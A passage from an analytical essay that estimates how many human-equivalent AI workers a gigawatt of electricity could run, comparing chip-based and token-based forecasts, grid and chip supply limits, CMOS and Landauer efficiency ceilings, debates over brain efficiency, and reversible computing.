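An H100 running all year at 500 watts uses 4.38 megawatt-hours, so this would power 44 million chips. The essay then halved the number to allow for cooling and other practical problems. Its estimate for the whole world was 76 million chips and about 40 million workers. That chip count is close to what follows from another forecast in the essay, that data centres would have 96 gigawatts by 2026, with at least 40% for AI. Forty percent is about 38 gigawatts, enough for 77 million chips at 500 watts each.

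The essay's guess works out to forty million workers on 38 gigawatts, or about a million human-equivalents per gigawatt, which is well within the range of the later counts. Epoch AI's count and the others based on tokens or prices give two to five human-equivalents per H100, while the essay assumes one. But the essay also allows only a kilowatt per chip after the halving, so the two differences partly offset each other.

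The essay tripled its figure of 40 million because the AIs wouldn't sleep, and said the result would in effect double the American labour force of 168 million people. Tripling gives 120 million, which would increase the labour force by about 70%. Allowing for weekends as well raises the multiplier to 4.2 and the total to 168 million, which would double it.

It also considered using the same chips on a few very hard research questions. If each attempt took a thousand times one worker's effort and only 1% succeeded, there would still be 400 breakthroughs.

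The main concern in the essay was chip supply. The essay estimated that the project would need about 33 million chips to start with, at a time when NVIDIA aimed to make 1.5 to 2 million a year, and that the chips might last only one to three years in heavy use. The world now has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, which is already enough computing power for the workforce the essay described. It is still uncertain whether an AI running on one H100 could do any job, as the essay assumed.

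### Starting from the work

A forecast published in 2026 instead starts with a share of the world's labour and calculates how much electricity AI would need to do that work. It measures work in workdays, each being the amount a person does in eight hours.

The forecast gets from work to electricity through prices. An AI needs about 12 million tokens for a workday, and tokens cost about $1.40 per million. Delivering the service takes 60% of the price, and electricity is 12% of that. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, one workday therefore uses

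12 × $1.40 × 0.6 × 0.12 / $0.06 ≈ 20 kilowatt-hours.

Most of the 12 million tokens are text that an agent reads repeatedly, so they aren't comparable with the 240,000 that Epoch AI allows for a day of human thought. The forecast uses a range for each input, such as half a million to 70 million tokens per workday, and repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random.

If an AI uses 20 kilowatt-hours to do one person's eight-hour workday, it draws 2.5 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could run 400,000 human-equivalents. Doing the work of a billion people, at about 250 workdays a year each, would take around 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 15% of the world's electricity. Matching a tenth of the global workforce would take 2,000 terawatt-hours, and matching all of it would take 20,000. AI labour equal to five times the present workforce would need 100,000 terawatt-hours, more than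 three times what the world generates.

The first version of the forecast was far more pessimistic. It assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700 a day. A reader then pointed to costs that SemiAnalysis had published for real agent work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours of that work cost between $7 and $30. The revised forecast assumes about $17 a day, roughly one-fortieth of the original figure. It also focuses on AI doing 50% of the world's work, where the first version focused on about 3%.

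That revision is probably in the right direction, but analysts' work may take unusually few tokens to automate, because it divides into steps and mistakes are fairly easy to spot. The forecast keeps a wide range for tokens because work that takes more judgement might need many more, and because failed attempts use tokens too.

The forecast allows for electricity production to grow by 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for four years, or 4,000 in total. It concludes that for AI to do half the world's work by 2030, it must use no more than about 10 million tokens to do a workday's work. But on the forecast's own central figures, 10 million tokens per workday would require over 8,000 terawatt-hours, twice the growth allowed, so the limit would be nearer 5 million.

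The forecast's second problem is the share of costs that goes on electricity. One of its main sources estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. At full load that is 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, but the forecast converts dollars back to energy at 6 cents. Using 15 cents both times would cut a workday to about 8 kilowatt-hours. Half the world's work would then take about 4,000 terawatt-hours, which just fits. The two errors roughly cancel, so the limit of 10 million tokens looks about right. The corrected figure is about a million human-equivalents per gigawatt, the same as the essay's.

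The agreement shouldn't give us much confidence. The forecast would count every price cut as an energy saving, even one caused only by competition. It also estimates delivery costs from company margins, which vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic spend about 60% of revenue on delivery, while DeepSeek claims it could spend as little as 15.5%.

### What runs short first

The world has enough electricity for the AI chips it makes. The IEA forecasts that the world's consumption will grow 3.6% in 2026, which adds about 1,000 terawatt-hours, or 118 gigawatts on average. The AI chips sold that year would draw perhaps 20 of those gigawatts.

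Relative to the expected growth in electricity consumption, the new chips would draw much more power in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone there. If that share holds for 2026, the new chips there would draw an average of 13 to 18 gigawatts. But IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total American consumption will rise by close to 2% a year, or about 9 gigawatts. Either some of the chips will sit idle until power is available, or more of them will go abroad, or the forecast is too low.

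Grid connections are the usual cause of delay, so developers are trying to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. This is difficult because a site that supplies itself needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover swings in load and generator failures. Turbines are also in high demand, with orders up 70% in 2025. Developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

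Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that the United States will probably find the power anyway, because energy costs so little compared with chips. Spread over five years, a one-gigawatt site costs $7 billion a year before electricity, which adds about $500 million a year at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Paying three times the normal price for power would raise the total by only about 14%, and leaving the chips idle would waste far more money. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days. Sites seven times that size may take much longer, because many buyers want the same turbines.

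Grids also have spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. The American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours without power. At the middle count, 76 gigawatts would run 150 million human-equivalents. Ostrovsky admits that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

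Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. This gives some support both to Li's method of counting agents by memory and to the view on 01.me that packaging is scarcer.

Software developers alone might want more computing than was available at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million developers and that 47% use AI every day. If all those daily users used it as intensively as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. NVIDIA's newest chips could supply only about 500 million tokens a second with very long inputs, though far more by reusing stored text. These figures suggest that supply is tight but don't prove a shortage.

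Forecasts for 2030 differ mainly in how much these limits slow growth. In the IEA projection that Our World in Data uses, AI-focused sites consume 465 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 53 gigawatts. Ostrovsky says that on current trends American AI sites alone could reach 100 gigawatts of capacity. If the United States keeps 72% of the total, worldwide capacity would be about 140 gigawatts and the average draw 83 to 111 gigawatts, around twice the IEA's figure.

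The IEA's projection looks low to me given recent chip sales. If companies install all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026, AI sites will draw 36 to 48 gigawatts on average, so the projection would leave little room for growth over the following four years. It could still be right if enough chips have to wait for a grid connection, or if investors lose patience. The IEA expects bottlenecks to restrain growth until 2030 and sees more uncertainty after that.

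### How long it would take to fill the grid

At the 2025 rate of 17 gigawatts of chips a year, chipmakers would need about 190 years to make enough chips to use all the world's electricity. At the 2026 rate of 30 gigawatts a year, they would need about 107 years, or 13 to use all the electricity on the American grid. These figures assume every chip runs at full power. Chips usually run at 60–80% of full power, so using the same electricity would take more chips and therefore more years.

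At a constant rate of production, chips would never use all of the grid's power, because old ones wear out or become obsolete. If chips last five years, making 30 gigawatts' worth a year supports a fleet of at most 150 gigawatts, which is under 5% of the world's electricity. That fleet would still run 300 million human-equivalents at the middle count.

Chip production is growing, however. If the power needed by each year's new chips kept growing 1.8-fold each year, the fleet would pass American electricity consumption in 2030 and world consumption in 2033. But the chips made in 2033 alone would need over 1,700 gigawatts. The Amazon site built for Anthropic cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that price, housing and equipping the 2033 chips would cost more than $50 trillion, nearly half of what the world economy now produces in a year.

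## Near the physical limits

Better chips could raise the count without more power. A gigawatt of Rubins at full utilization could run 1.6 million human-equivalents if C is 10^15 FLOP/s. The best available estimate is that chips of the same basic kind could become nearly 200 times as efficient, and the thermodynamic limit is far higher still.

### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, in which transistors store ones and zeros as electric charge. Each time a transistor switches, the chip turns the stored energy into heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency CMOS could reach. They considered the energy lost in switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and current leaking through transistors that are off.

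The estimate for switching is the energy of one switch multiplied by the number of switches in an operation. Landauer's minimum is too little energy for a working transistor, because random heat would keep flipping it, so the estimate uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or roughly 10 to 350 times the minimum. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch each time, which gives 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick, so 30 is very optimistic, and the estimate's range extends to 3,000 switches.

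Wires can use as much energy as the transistors, or more. A chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and for one operation this takes

c × L × n × V^2 joules,

where c is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it takes per volt), L is the length of each wire, n is the number of wires, and V is the voltage. Lowering the voltage helps most because the formula squares it. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy by a factor of 49. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but they would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work that way. They think the wire per transistor might shrink from about 240 nanometres to 12.5. Capacitance has hardly changed in 15 years.

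Leakage is negligible with the fin-shaped transistors that became common in the 2010s. Eighty billion of them would leak about a hundredth of a watt in total, compared with 520 watts for the same number of an older type.

Combining random draws from all these ranges gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. (The paper's table lists the best case for wires as 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, which looks like a misprint. Multiplying the inputs gives 1.3 × 10^19, and the final estimate is too high to have come from the smaller number.) Multiplying two numbers pairs every bit of one with every bit of the other, so 16-bit arithmetic takes about 16 times the energy of 4-bit arithmetic. The ceiling is therefore 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

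At C = 10^15 and full utilization, a gigawatt of such chips would run 290 million human-equivalents at 16 bits or 4.7 billion at 4 bits. At 5% to 30% utilization, the 16-bit figure falls to between 15 and 87 million. Even that range is too high, because it counts only the energy used by the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one 16-bit number from a chip's main memory now takes about 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it, and cooling takes power too.

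At 30% utilization, Rubin chips would need to become about a hundred times as efficient for a gigawatt to run as many minds as the number of human brains it could power. The central estimate of the ceiling is about 180 times the Rubin's all-in efficiency, which would make this possible. But the estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the odds that it is possible are only a little better than even. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s.

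Later papers give different figures without redoing the calculation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues for a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), but their estimate works out to 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16. A Rubin already uses only 50 to 70 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, so 100 can't be a floor for 4-bit arithmetic. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts designs beyond digital CMOS at 1 to 100 femtojoules, 100 to 10,000 times below today's whole systems. Some of these designs multiply with analog circuits, which need far fewer transistors. At full utilization, they would run 10 million to 1 billion human-equivalents per gigawatt, a range that includes the 16-bit CMOS ceiling.

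### Counting erasures

Whatever a computer is made of, Landauer's limit allows a gigawatt at room temperature at most 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second. If each operation erases b bits and a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, the count is

N = 3.5 × 10^29 / (10^15 × b) = 3.5 × 10^14 / b.

The value of b depends first on the arithmetic. Adding two n-bit numbers and keeping only the answer loses about n bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not lose more than 16 bits, since the inputs contain only 16.

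Circuits also erase intermediate results. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an ideal circuit erases n bits and a more realistic one n × log n, or 16 and 64 bits for 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith put the figure for current designs at about 500 bits for an 8-bit multiplication. A gigawatt would therefore run 22 trillion human-equivalents if b is 16, 5.5 trillion if it is 64, and 700 billion if it is 500. Even 700 billion is more than 2,000 times the 16-bit CMOS ceiling.

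*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) expresses the same split as a formula, multiplying the minimum number of bit erasures an algorithm needs by an overhead factor for the hardware. That factor is enormous for ordinary chips. Even at the CMOS ceiling, an operation on two 4-bit inputs uses as much energy as erasing 74,000 bits.

Cooling the machine doesn't get around the limit, at least on Earth. The minimum energy per erasure falls in proportion to temperature, but a refrigerator must then pump the heat out into a warm room, and even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the machine saves. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and switches for an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature. A perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat from the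 bit. With the refrigerator's energy included, the total is five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators need much more energy.

### If the brain is already near the limit

In the Landauer counts, C and b are chosen as if they were unrelated to the brain's power use. With C at 10^15 and b at 16, thinking takes 1.6 × 10^16 erasures a second, which could use as little as 46 microwatts. The brain uses 20 watts, so quoting 22 trillion minds per gigawatt means assuming that the brain uses more than 400,000 times as much energy as its thinking requires.

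If the brain is instead as efficient as physics allows, it erases about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, the most that 20 watts can power at body temperature. A machine that made the same erasures at the same temperature would also need 20 watts, so a gigawatt could run at most 50 million human-equivalents, however good the engineering.

Anyone who thinks the brain is near the limit can't choose C and b independently. Their product has to be 7 × 10^21 for a machine that repeats the brain's erasures, so if C is 10^15, b has to be 7 million. No arithmetic circuit needs to erase that many bits in one operation. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, either the brain is far from the limit or most of its erasures are unnecessary for the task.

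An AI that reaches the same result with fewer erasures can also exceed 50 million. A gigawatt can already run 27 million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on chips less than 1% as efficient as the CMOS ceiling. One session may well do less than one person's work, but more efficient chips could make up the difference. I doubt 50 million will be a limit for the kinds of work language models do.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

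Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency*, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. If he is right, most of the possible improvement in hardware will already have been made by the time it matches the brain, so AI is less likely to far surpass people soon afterwards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is a million times less efficient than possible, which would let hardware keep improving for decades after AI matched people.

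According to Cannell, Landauer's minimum of about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) is enough only for a bit that is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%, and highly reliable bits need about 1 electronvolt.

He then adds the wiring. In his model, a signal uses that energy again for every nanometre it travels, which is roughly an electron's wavelength at this energy. This predicts about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what wires in real chips use. For all the brain's fibres, at an average of 10 bits a second, the model gives about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

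Synapses use about as much power again. Cannell treats each one as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. Random variation in that count limits the precision. With 100,000 particles, the typical variation is about 300, or one part in 300, which is roughly 8-bit precision. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane at a real synapse.

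The match with measured wires and ions is good evidence that the brain is well built for what it's made of. But Cannell adds up wiring and synapses to get a minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts for a brain-like machine, so a gigawatt could run between 500 million and 5 billion of them, compared with 50 million brains. He also thinks a smaller machine could be even more efficient, because shorter wires lose less energy, although it would be harder to cool.

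Cannell uses the same model to explain why brains are slow. A circuit that does the same work a thousand times faster uses a thousand times the power, so speeding up an artificial brain from a thousand cycles a second to a million would raise its power use from 10 watts to 10 kilowatts. The number of human-equivalents per gigawatt wouldn't change, since each fast mind would do the thinking of a thousand people.

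### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three energy requirements. A reliable bit has to store more energy than Landauer's minimum of 0.018 electronvolts, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the minimum has to become heat. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. By the essay's reading, Cannell's method needs about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while digital multiplication needs less than 0.32.

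The objection about wires is the simplest. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. The essay's example is a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires and light can also carry signals with very little loss.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do throw this energy away, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He considers light too bulky to replace the short wires inside a chip and superconductors impractical for now. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, and present engineering difficulties can't rule out future inventions the way thermodynamics can.

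Cannell is more pessimistic than Ho and colleagues about how much conventional chips can still improve. He puts the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 207 for the later H100, with a wide spread that easily includes 100.

Other estimates of the brain's efficiency differ enormously because they count different things. Sandberg divided the brain's energy use among its synapses and compared each share with the Landauer limit for running one Hodgkin–Huxley model per synapse. He found that synapses were within a factor of 17 of the limit, but his value for the limit was too low, and correcting it reduces the factor to about 7. The simpler Izhikevich model needs only about a hundredth as many operations, so using it instead puts the brain's energy use at about 650 times the limit. Sandberg's other estimate, which counts one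 lost bit per spike, puts it at more than 10 billion times the limit.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain closest to the Landauer limit, finding that the 3 watts it spends on computing and communication are only 1.26 times the minimum. The paper reaches this figure by assuming 6 × 10^18 operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, as if the brain did 64-bit arithmetic. That rate is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range of FLOP/s, and the precision is far beyond the five bits or so of a synapse. At 10^15 operations a second and 10 erased bits each, the same 3 watts would be about 100,000 times the minimum.

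Jess Riedel, one of the physicists who advised on Carlsmith's research, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the physical limit, and mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan compare a Landauer bound on the brain to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. The best reason for caution is the physicist David Wolpert's argument that the brain uses so much energy that there has presumably been strong evolutionary pressure to make it efficient (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

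Evolution could only optimise what cells can do, though. A neuron signals by letting ions flow across its membrane, then pumps them back, and selection could not replace this with a single electron moving along a wire. The evidence seems to favour the view that the brain is close to as energy-efficient as living tissue can be, but far from Landauer's limit.

### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. Landauer thought this was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), because the computer would have to keep a record of every step and would soon run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that the computer could run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the temporary records to their starting state without erasing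 them. This takes twice as long, though Bennett showed in 1989 that a little extra memory can shorten the delay considerably.

The electronics have to change as well. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the power supply abruptly, and the rush of current turns much of the energy into heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and sends the charge back for reuse, a method called adiabatic switching. Vaire Computing, a London company, makes such chips.

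Gradual switching makes a chip slower. Taking twice as long over each step halves the energy lost in that step. A chip at half the clock speed therefore uses a quarter of the power, and two of them do the work of one ordinary chip with half the power, according to *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025). Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, worked out the exact relation between heat and speed in 2022. This approach suits AI because AI work is already split among many chips.

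Reversible computing needs many more chips, however. Slowing every chip tenfold would cut its power use a hundredfold, so a gigawatt could power a hundred times as many chips and do ten times as much computation. If the chips matched the Rubin at full speed, that would mean 40 million chips instead of 400,000. At current prices they would cost well over a trillion dollars, while ten ordinary one-gigawatt sites could do the same work for about $350 billion. Electricity is only a small part of a site's cost, so reversible computing won't pay on this scale until chips are much cheaper or power is much scarcer.

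Partly reversible chips also waste energy when they lose information. A circuit can recover the charge in a wire only if it still has information about whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. Otherwise, *RENESIS* (2026) explains, the wire discharges completely and all its energy becomes heat. For a typical gate today, that is at least 10^-16 joules, about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. *RENESIS* is software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and checks whether the energy saved justifies the extra wires and steps.

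Test chips so far have saved modest amounts of energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River, tested in August 2025, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it was the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which matches the 30% saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second.

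A 30% saving would raise the number of minds per gigawatt by about 40%, roughly what ordinary chips gain in a year. Ice River isn't a fair test of how much energy the method can save. Earley told eeNews Europe that her team had concentrated on the part that recycles energy and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would focus more on logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before, but still had a challenge ahead.

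*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a reversible circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would give 30 times as many operations per joule as a chip that recycled none. This result appears to come from modelling, and nobody has shown that a whole processor could keep its losses that low. Wolpert said in 2020 that physicists in his field regarded reversible computing as a non-starter.

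If reversible computing worked perfectly, physics would no longer give a useful limit. A mind that had to erase only the words it produced, at 8.4 tokens a second and about 17 bits per token, would need about 140 bit erasures a second. A gigawatt could power more than 10^27 such minds. Heat from running at finite speed and from correcting errors would keep any real machine far below that number.

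### Sunlight

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 170 million gigawatts. The Sun's whole output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how many brain-equivalents could run on power supplies of this size. The name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by whether they used the power available to a planet, a star or a galaxy.

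Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule and 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, which gives 100,000 human-equivalents per gigawatt, 10^12 on a planet's power, and 3.8 × 10^22 on the Sun's. His planetary figure uses a round 10^16 watts. Using the actual sunlight reaching Earth raises the count to 1.7 × 10^13, or about 2,000 human-equivalents for every person alive, on hardware roughly like today's.

The table applies the limits to the same supplies. Apart from the first two rows, it uses C = 10^15 and full utilization.

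| Efficiency assumed | Per gigawatt | Sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP per joule, C = 10^16 | 100,000 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| As efficient as a 20-watt brain | 50 million | 9 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^25 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16 bits | 290 million | 5 × 10^16 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Landauer limit, b = 500 | 700 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Landauer limit, b = 16 | 22 trillion | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^30 |

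Power is the only well-measured input here. C is as uncertain as before, E now depends on machines nobody knows how to build, and the share of the light that a civilisation could capture and use for thinking is a guess. Using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would leave none for plants.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, makes the more restrained assumption that computing could use at most 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. With the efficiency ceiling from Ho and colleagues, that gives at most 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. At C = 10^15, this would run about 6 × 10^15 human-equivalents with 4-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10^14 with 16-bit. The low end of *GATE*'s range uses today's energy consumption and much less efficient chips, while the high end uses the Earth's entire energy budget and much better ones. The ends differ by a factor of about 5 million,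 not counting uncertainty about the brain.

A shell of computers around the Sun has to radiate its waste heat into space, and a larger shell can do this at a lower temperature. A shell four times as wide runs at half the absolute temperature and can make twice as many erasures with the same power. Unlike refrigeration on Earth, this cooling needs no extra energy, because space is already cold.

Materials might run out before power does. It would take about 1.5 × 10^23 Rubin chips to use the Sun's whole output. If each chip and its share of the rack weighed 20 kilograms, their total mass would be half that of the Earth.

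## What the counts share and what drives them apart

Every count so far, from GPT-4's training cluster to a shell of computers around the Sun, divides the useful arithmetic that the power can run each second by C, the FLOP/s that one person's thinking needs. The counts use roughly the same figure for how much arithmetic present chips can do per joule, but their values of C differ enormously.

### Every count in one table

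Some authors state C outright, while others only give figures that imply it. Davidson's figures imply 10^13 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI's 2025 count of digital workers implies 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s (1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per eight-hour workday).

Li and Bye, Milkweed, 01.me and the 2025 essay that gave each worker one H100 count workers per chip. For these, the table divides the chip's peak 8-bit throughput by the number of workers per chip and assumes utilization of 5% to 30%. Situational Awareness gives no model size, so its row uses Davidson's 10^12 FLOP per token.

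| Count | Power (GW) | Human-equivalents per gigawatt | Useful FLOP per joule | FLOP/s per human-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2027 | 5–7.5 | 13–20 million | 2–3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 0.02 | 15 million | 1.5 × 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 27 million | 1–7 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, GPT-5 | 0.67 | 3.5 million | 1.7 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 |
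| AI 2027, detailed table | 0.6 | 32 million | 1.7 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Milkweed | 5.6 | 1.4 million | 0.7–4 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 |
| 01.me | 5 | 1.3 million | 0.7–4 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 |
| One H100 per worker | 38 | 1 million | 1–6 × 10^11 | 1–6 × 10^14 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 69 | 0.5–2.5 million | 1–7 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^15 |
| *Counting AGIs*, method 4 | 143 | 0.14–1.6 million | 1.8 × 10^11 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
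| Epoch AI, 2025, by brain | 0.67 | 170,000 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 10^15 |
| Rubins at 16 bits | 1 | 80,000–480,000 | 0.8–5 × 10^11 | 10^15 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16 bits | 1 | 290 million | 2.9 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Sharma, a planet's power | 10^7 | 100,000 | 10^12 | 10^16 |
| Macaque model, scaled to a human brain | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected | 81,000 | 0.000012 | 5 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^23 |

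The last four rows use peak speeds, so they ignore the time that chips spend waiting.

Excluding the CMOS ceiling, AI 2027 gives the highest count per gigawatt, more than 10^12 times the lowest, which is Stiefel and Coggan's. C accounts for a factor of about 8 × 10^9 of that difference, and useful arithmetic per joule for only about 340. The factor of 340 overstates the disagreement about hardware, because Stiefel and Coggan started from an older supercomputer and AI 2027 from chips that a company might design for itself. Without these two counts and the CMOS ceiling, useful arithmetic per joule varies about 50-fold and C by a factor of 100 million.

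Epoch AI's two counts use the same chips at the same utilization, so the whole 20-fold gap between them comes from C. AI 2027's count and Epoch AI's GPT-5 count imply the same C, but they differ ninefold because AI 2027 forecasts better chips.

Estimates also stop agreeing about hardware once they assume machines that nobody has built. Going from the CMOS ceiling to the Landauer limit, at 16 erasures per operation, raises the count another 75,000-fold. For the distant future, E is about as uncertain as C.

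### How much each input moves the count

N is inversely proportional to C, so a tenfold error in C changes the count tenfold. A tenfold error in utilization would do the same, but utilization can't plausibly be that far off. How much each input adds to the uncertainty in N therefore depends on how wide its range is. Powers of ten are a convenient measure of that width, because multiplying factors then only requires adding their exponents.

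| Input | Range | Factor | Powers of ten | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 4.0 | 91% |
| Number format | 4 to 16 bits on a Rubin | 8.75 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 6 | 0.8 | 3% |

If the three errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add:

√(4.0² + 0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 4.2 powers of ten.

The high count is about 15,000 times the low count. Knowing the utilization and the number format exactly would reduce that factor only to 10,000, while knowing C exactly and leaving the other two uncertain would reduce it to about 17. If C could be as high as 10^21, its spread would double to eight powers of ten and its share of the variance would rise to 98%. The dispute over all-in power matters little, since it changes the Rubin count by at most a factor of two, or 0.3 powers of ten.

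Chip efficiency improves slowly compared with a range this wide. At 40% a year, a 10,000-fold improvement would take 27 years, but ordinary chips would reach their estimated efficiency ceiling after about 15.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because the ranges don't all mean the same thing. Epoch AI based its range for utilization partly on estimates for particular models, while Carlsmith's range for C reflects his judgement about which models of a neuron are good enough. The errors also aren't independent. Someone who thinks a brain needs only simple sums of incoming spikes can use a low C and 4-bit arithmetic, while someone who thinks it needs Hodgkin and Huxley's equations must use a high C and probably 32-bit arithmetic. At full utilization, a gigawatt of Rubins runs 1.4 billion human-equivalents on the simple view and about 520 on the detailed one, so this disagreement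 about neurons alone produces a spread of 6.4 powers of ten.

### Whether counting tokens avoids the problem

Counting tokens doesn't require knowing what dendrites do, because the person's side of the comparison is a number of tokens per workday. Epoch AI's figures for that number run from 240,000, based on the speed of human thought, to 8 million, based on METR's software tasks. The range is a factor of 33, or 1.5 powers of ten. Other inputs, such as the guess at GPT-5's size, add uncertainty, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the whole count still spans only a factor of 750, a twentieth of the 15,000 above.

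The method also provides evidence about C. If a system can do a task, its computation is enough for that task, whatever goes on inside neurons. GPT-6 Astra's physics answers cost so little that the electricity behind a day's expert work could average at most 4.7 kilowatts. At the worked example's 2 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule, that is just under 10^15 FLOP/s. This limit would still hold for the physics problems if the brain were shown to do the equivalent of 10^21 FLOP/s.

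However, the evidence covers only the tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI says there are many tasks that current AIs can't do with any amount of inference compute, and for those the count is zero, because there's no number of tokens to put in the formula. The compute may also vary a great deal among the tasks AI can do, and Epoch AI notes that in its GATE model, the compute needed to run an AI can depend on the task. A brain-based count estimates how many people's work the chips could do if someone had the right software. Using existing software instead, as a token-based count does, still leaves open how much of a person's work "equivalent" covers.

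A low success rate doesn't necessarily rule an agent out. If the agent succeeds once in ten attempts and a program can pick out the good one, the work takes ten times as many tokens and the count falls by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the range for C. But retrying helps only if the agent can succeed and someone can easily recognise success, and a lot of office work doesn't meet both conditions.

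### Epoch AI's employee test

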